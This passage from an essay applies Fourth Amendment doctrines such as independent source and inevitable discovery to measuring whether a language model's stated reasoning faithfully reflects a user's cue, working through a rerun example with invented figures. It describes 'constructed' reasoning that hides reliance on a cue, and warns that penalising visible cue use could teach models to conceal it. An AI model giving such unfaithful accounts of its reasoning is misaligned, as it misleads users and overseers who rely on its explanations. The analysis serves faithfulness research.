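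The two readings differ when either of two causes would have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a table that has a leg at each corner and one in the centre. The table stays up if you remove the centre leg, but that doesn't show that the leg carried no weight. Similarly, if a model would have given the same answer without a guess, that doesn't show that the guess had no effect.

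A developer can get closer to the original run by replaying it with the same random numbers. Courts have no equivalent, because they can't rerun an investigation with the same chance events. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* describes a way to do the replay with very little extra memory. If deleting the guess makes the word the model chose more likely relative to some alternative, the replay won't switch to that alternative. But even if the replay produces the same words, the model might have used the guess in the original run.

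### Different reasons for asking

In his dissent in *Murray*, Marshall described the independent source exception as a practical judgement that exclusion sometimes does too little to discourage unlawful searches to justify losing the evidence. Under the attenuation test, courts also weigh how flagrant the misconduct was. A court can therefore admit evidence that an unlawful search helped to produce. A researcher who wants a true account of a model's reasoning has no such reason to disregard a cue's influence, and whether someone leaked the answer key by accident or on purpose does not affect that account.

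Throwing out a model's answer doesn't deter it either, because the model keeps nothing from the conversation. A developer could penalise constructed reasoning during training, but would first have to detect it. If the developer penalised only reasoning that openly relied on a cue, the model might learn to stop mentioning cues. Marshall similarly worried that officers could leave the break-in out of their warrant application.

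Police who enter a warehouse unlawfully have broken the law whether or not they tell the magistrate, but a model often does nothing wrong by using a cue. If a doctor who has examined a patient tells a model that she suspects pneumonia, the model should probably give her opinion some weight. If it does and says so, its reasoning can be both sensible and faithful. The reasoning is constructed if the model relies on her opinion but presents the diagnosis as the product of the test results alone.

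Disclosing a cue doesn't always make it acceptable to use, though. A model that said it marked down a job applicant because of her name would be faithfully describing an improper decision. Researchers who measure faithfulness therefore need a separate rule about which influences are acceptable. Courts already have much of that rule in the Fourth Amendment.

### Whether a model has intentions to examine

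Courts look for evidence of what officers intended. In *Murray*, for example, the majority saw nothing to suggest that the agents went in merely to find out whether a warrant was worth getting.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have meaning, and that models lack those intentions. It also reports the opposing view of Mandelkern and Linzen, who think the necessary intention may be very slight, such as a general intention to belong to a community of speakers. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have even that intention, but they see none that models can't.

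*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the intentions or agency that people attribute to them. It discusses Grindrod's argument that a model's words refer to things because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world, and the reply that a model could use such a mapping without doing so intentionally. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes like these to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more experiments may not resolve them.

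Most of the tests can be applied without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The question of what prompted a decision is partly about cause and effect, so researchers can ask whether a user's guess caused a model to write 0.8 without knowing the model's intent. But a model's own account is much weaker evidence than an officer's testimony, because a judge can question the officer about his plans, compare his story with what he told colleagues, and hold him to his oath.

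The dispute matters more for blame. An officer who hides a break-in is dishonest, but one who has forgotten what first made him suspicious is only mistaken. Whether this distinction applies to models depends on whether they have something like intentions, so calling a model's reasoning constructed is safer than calling it a lie.

### What a fresh copy can show

Marshall's shielded team is easy to reproduce with a model. You open a new conversation, ask the same question without the guess, and see whether the model also answers B there.

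If it does, that supports the claim that B is well founded, but not the claim that the first copy's explanation of B is faithful. If one student copies B from a note and another works it out, the second student's work doesn't make the first student's account of how he got there true.

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer imagined an extreme case where a demon leaves your beliefs true and your reasons adequate, but makes the beliefs rest on something else. You would be wrong only about why you held them. If a fresh copy of the model agrees, and even writes out the same derivation, that shows the model can reach B that way, but not that the first copy did.

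Even the support for B is limited, because the copy is prone to the same mistakes as the first model. On Jo's question about the car wash, a fresh copy would almost always have agreed with the first one, and both would have been wrong. A different model is less likely to make the same mistake, so its agreement is usually better evidence for the answer. But its agreement doesn't help estimate what the first model would have done without the guess.

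The shielding also has to be complete. If you paste the first copy's derivation into the new conversation, you are running a transplant test instead. Agreement is also weak evidence if you kept opening new conversations until one agreed with you.

### One answer through a sequence of tests

Suppose a user gives a model a four-option algebra problem and says she thinks the answer is B. The model answers B with a tidy derivation that doesn't mention her guess. She wants to know whether her guess decided the answer, because she plans to use the model on problems where she has no guess. This example uses invented numbers and treats the measured rates as exact.

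She first reads the derivation and finds no mistake. That supports B, but it doesn't show how the model reached it. The model doesn't mention her guess, but that is only weak evidence about whether it used the guess.

Next, she runs the problem 2,100 times in fresh conversations without the guess. The model answers B 900 times, or 43%. It can solve the problem unaided, but not nearly often enough to count as inevitable discovery.

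She then runs it 2,100 times with the guess, and it answers B 1,500 times, or 71%. By Tian and Pearl's limits, the guess accounts for between 600 and 1,200 of those 1,500, or 40% to 80%.

To narrow the range, she looks at the steps and finds that every run ending in B includes a particular substitution near the start. The model makes this substitution in 2,000 of the runs with the guess and 1,200 of the runs without it. She cuts the text just after the substitution and has the model continue, with and without the guess in the prompt. It reaches B 75% of the time in both cases, whichever kind of run the text came from.

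The guess can therefore have affected the answer only by leading the model to make the substitution. The substitution is missing from 900 of the runs without the guess and from 100 of the runs with the guess. So between 800 and 900 of the 2,000 runs that include both the guess and the substitution would have lacked the substitution if she had not shared her guess. That is 40% to 45%, and the same share applies to the runs that reached B.

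This last step assumes that the same chance factors would have applied after the substitution in the imagined run without the guess, and that these factors don't affect whether the model makes the substitution. Dawid and colleagues give the general formula, which can lower the upper limit but never raises the lower one. Evidence of this kind can therefore count against the guess being the cause, but not for it.

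A record made before the user gave her guess could do that. Suppose instead that she had first asked for a quick answer, and the model had said C. She could then continue that conversation 1,000 times with a neutral request for a full solution, and 1,000 times with a request that includes her guess. If the model switched to B in 100 of the neutral runs and 600 of the runs with her guess, at least 500 of those 600 answers, or 83%, would be due to her guess.

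### Who has to prove it

*Nix* and *Kastigar* put the burden of proof on the government. To see how this matters for a model, suppose a critic claims that the user's guess decided the model's answer and a defender claims that it didn't. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", which *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) equates with a probability of causation above 50%.

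| Evidence | Share of B answers owed to the guess | If the critic has the burden | If the defender has the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns only | 40% to 80% | Critic loses | Defender loses |
| Reruns and the substitution | 40% to 45% | Critic loses | Defender wins |
| Model had first answered C | 83% to 100% | Critic wins | Defender loses |

If the reruns are the only evidence, whichever side has the burden of proof loses, because the critic can't show that the true figure is above 50% and the defender can't show that it's below. Taking the midpoint, 60%, would be arbitrary, because nothing in the data makes 60% more likely than 45%. Dawid and colleagues end their paper by sympathizing with a judge whose best evidence puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

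The burden also depends on what the defender has to prove. After the user studies the substitution, the defender can show that the guess probably didn't decide the answer. But this evidence wouldn't be enough if the defender had to show that the guess had no influence at all, as *Kastigar* requires for compelled testimony, because the guess might have encouraged a substitution that the model would have made anyway.

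The courts' reasons for putting the burden on the government only partly apply here. The user broke no rule by offering a guess, and the developer broke none by letting her. But the developer, like the government, has most of the evidence. It can record the model's activations, save the random numbers, run the prompt thousands of times, and read the full chain of thought even when users see only a summary.

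If a developer presents a model's reasoning as an explanation of its answers, it makes sense for the developer to have to show that the explanation is faithful. A developer that presents the reasoning only as an argument for readers to check has less to prove. Someone who claims that a model followed a particular cue should also have some evidence, but a handful of reruns with and without the cue would be a reasonable start. If critics had to prove the whole case, a developer could win by not running the tests, because the range would stay at 40% to 80%.
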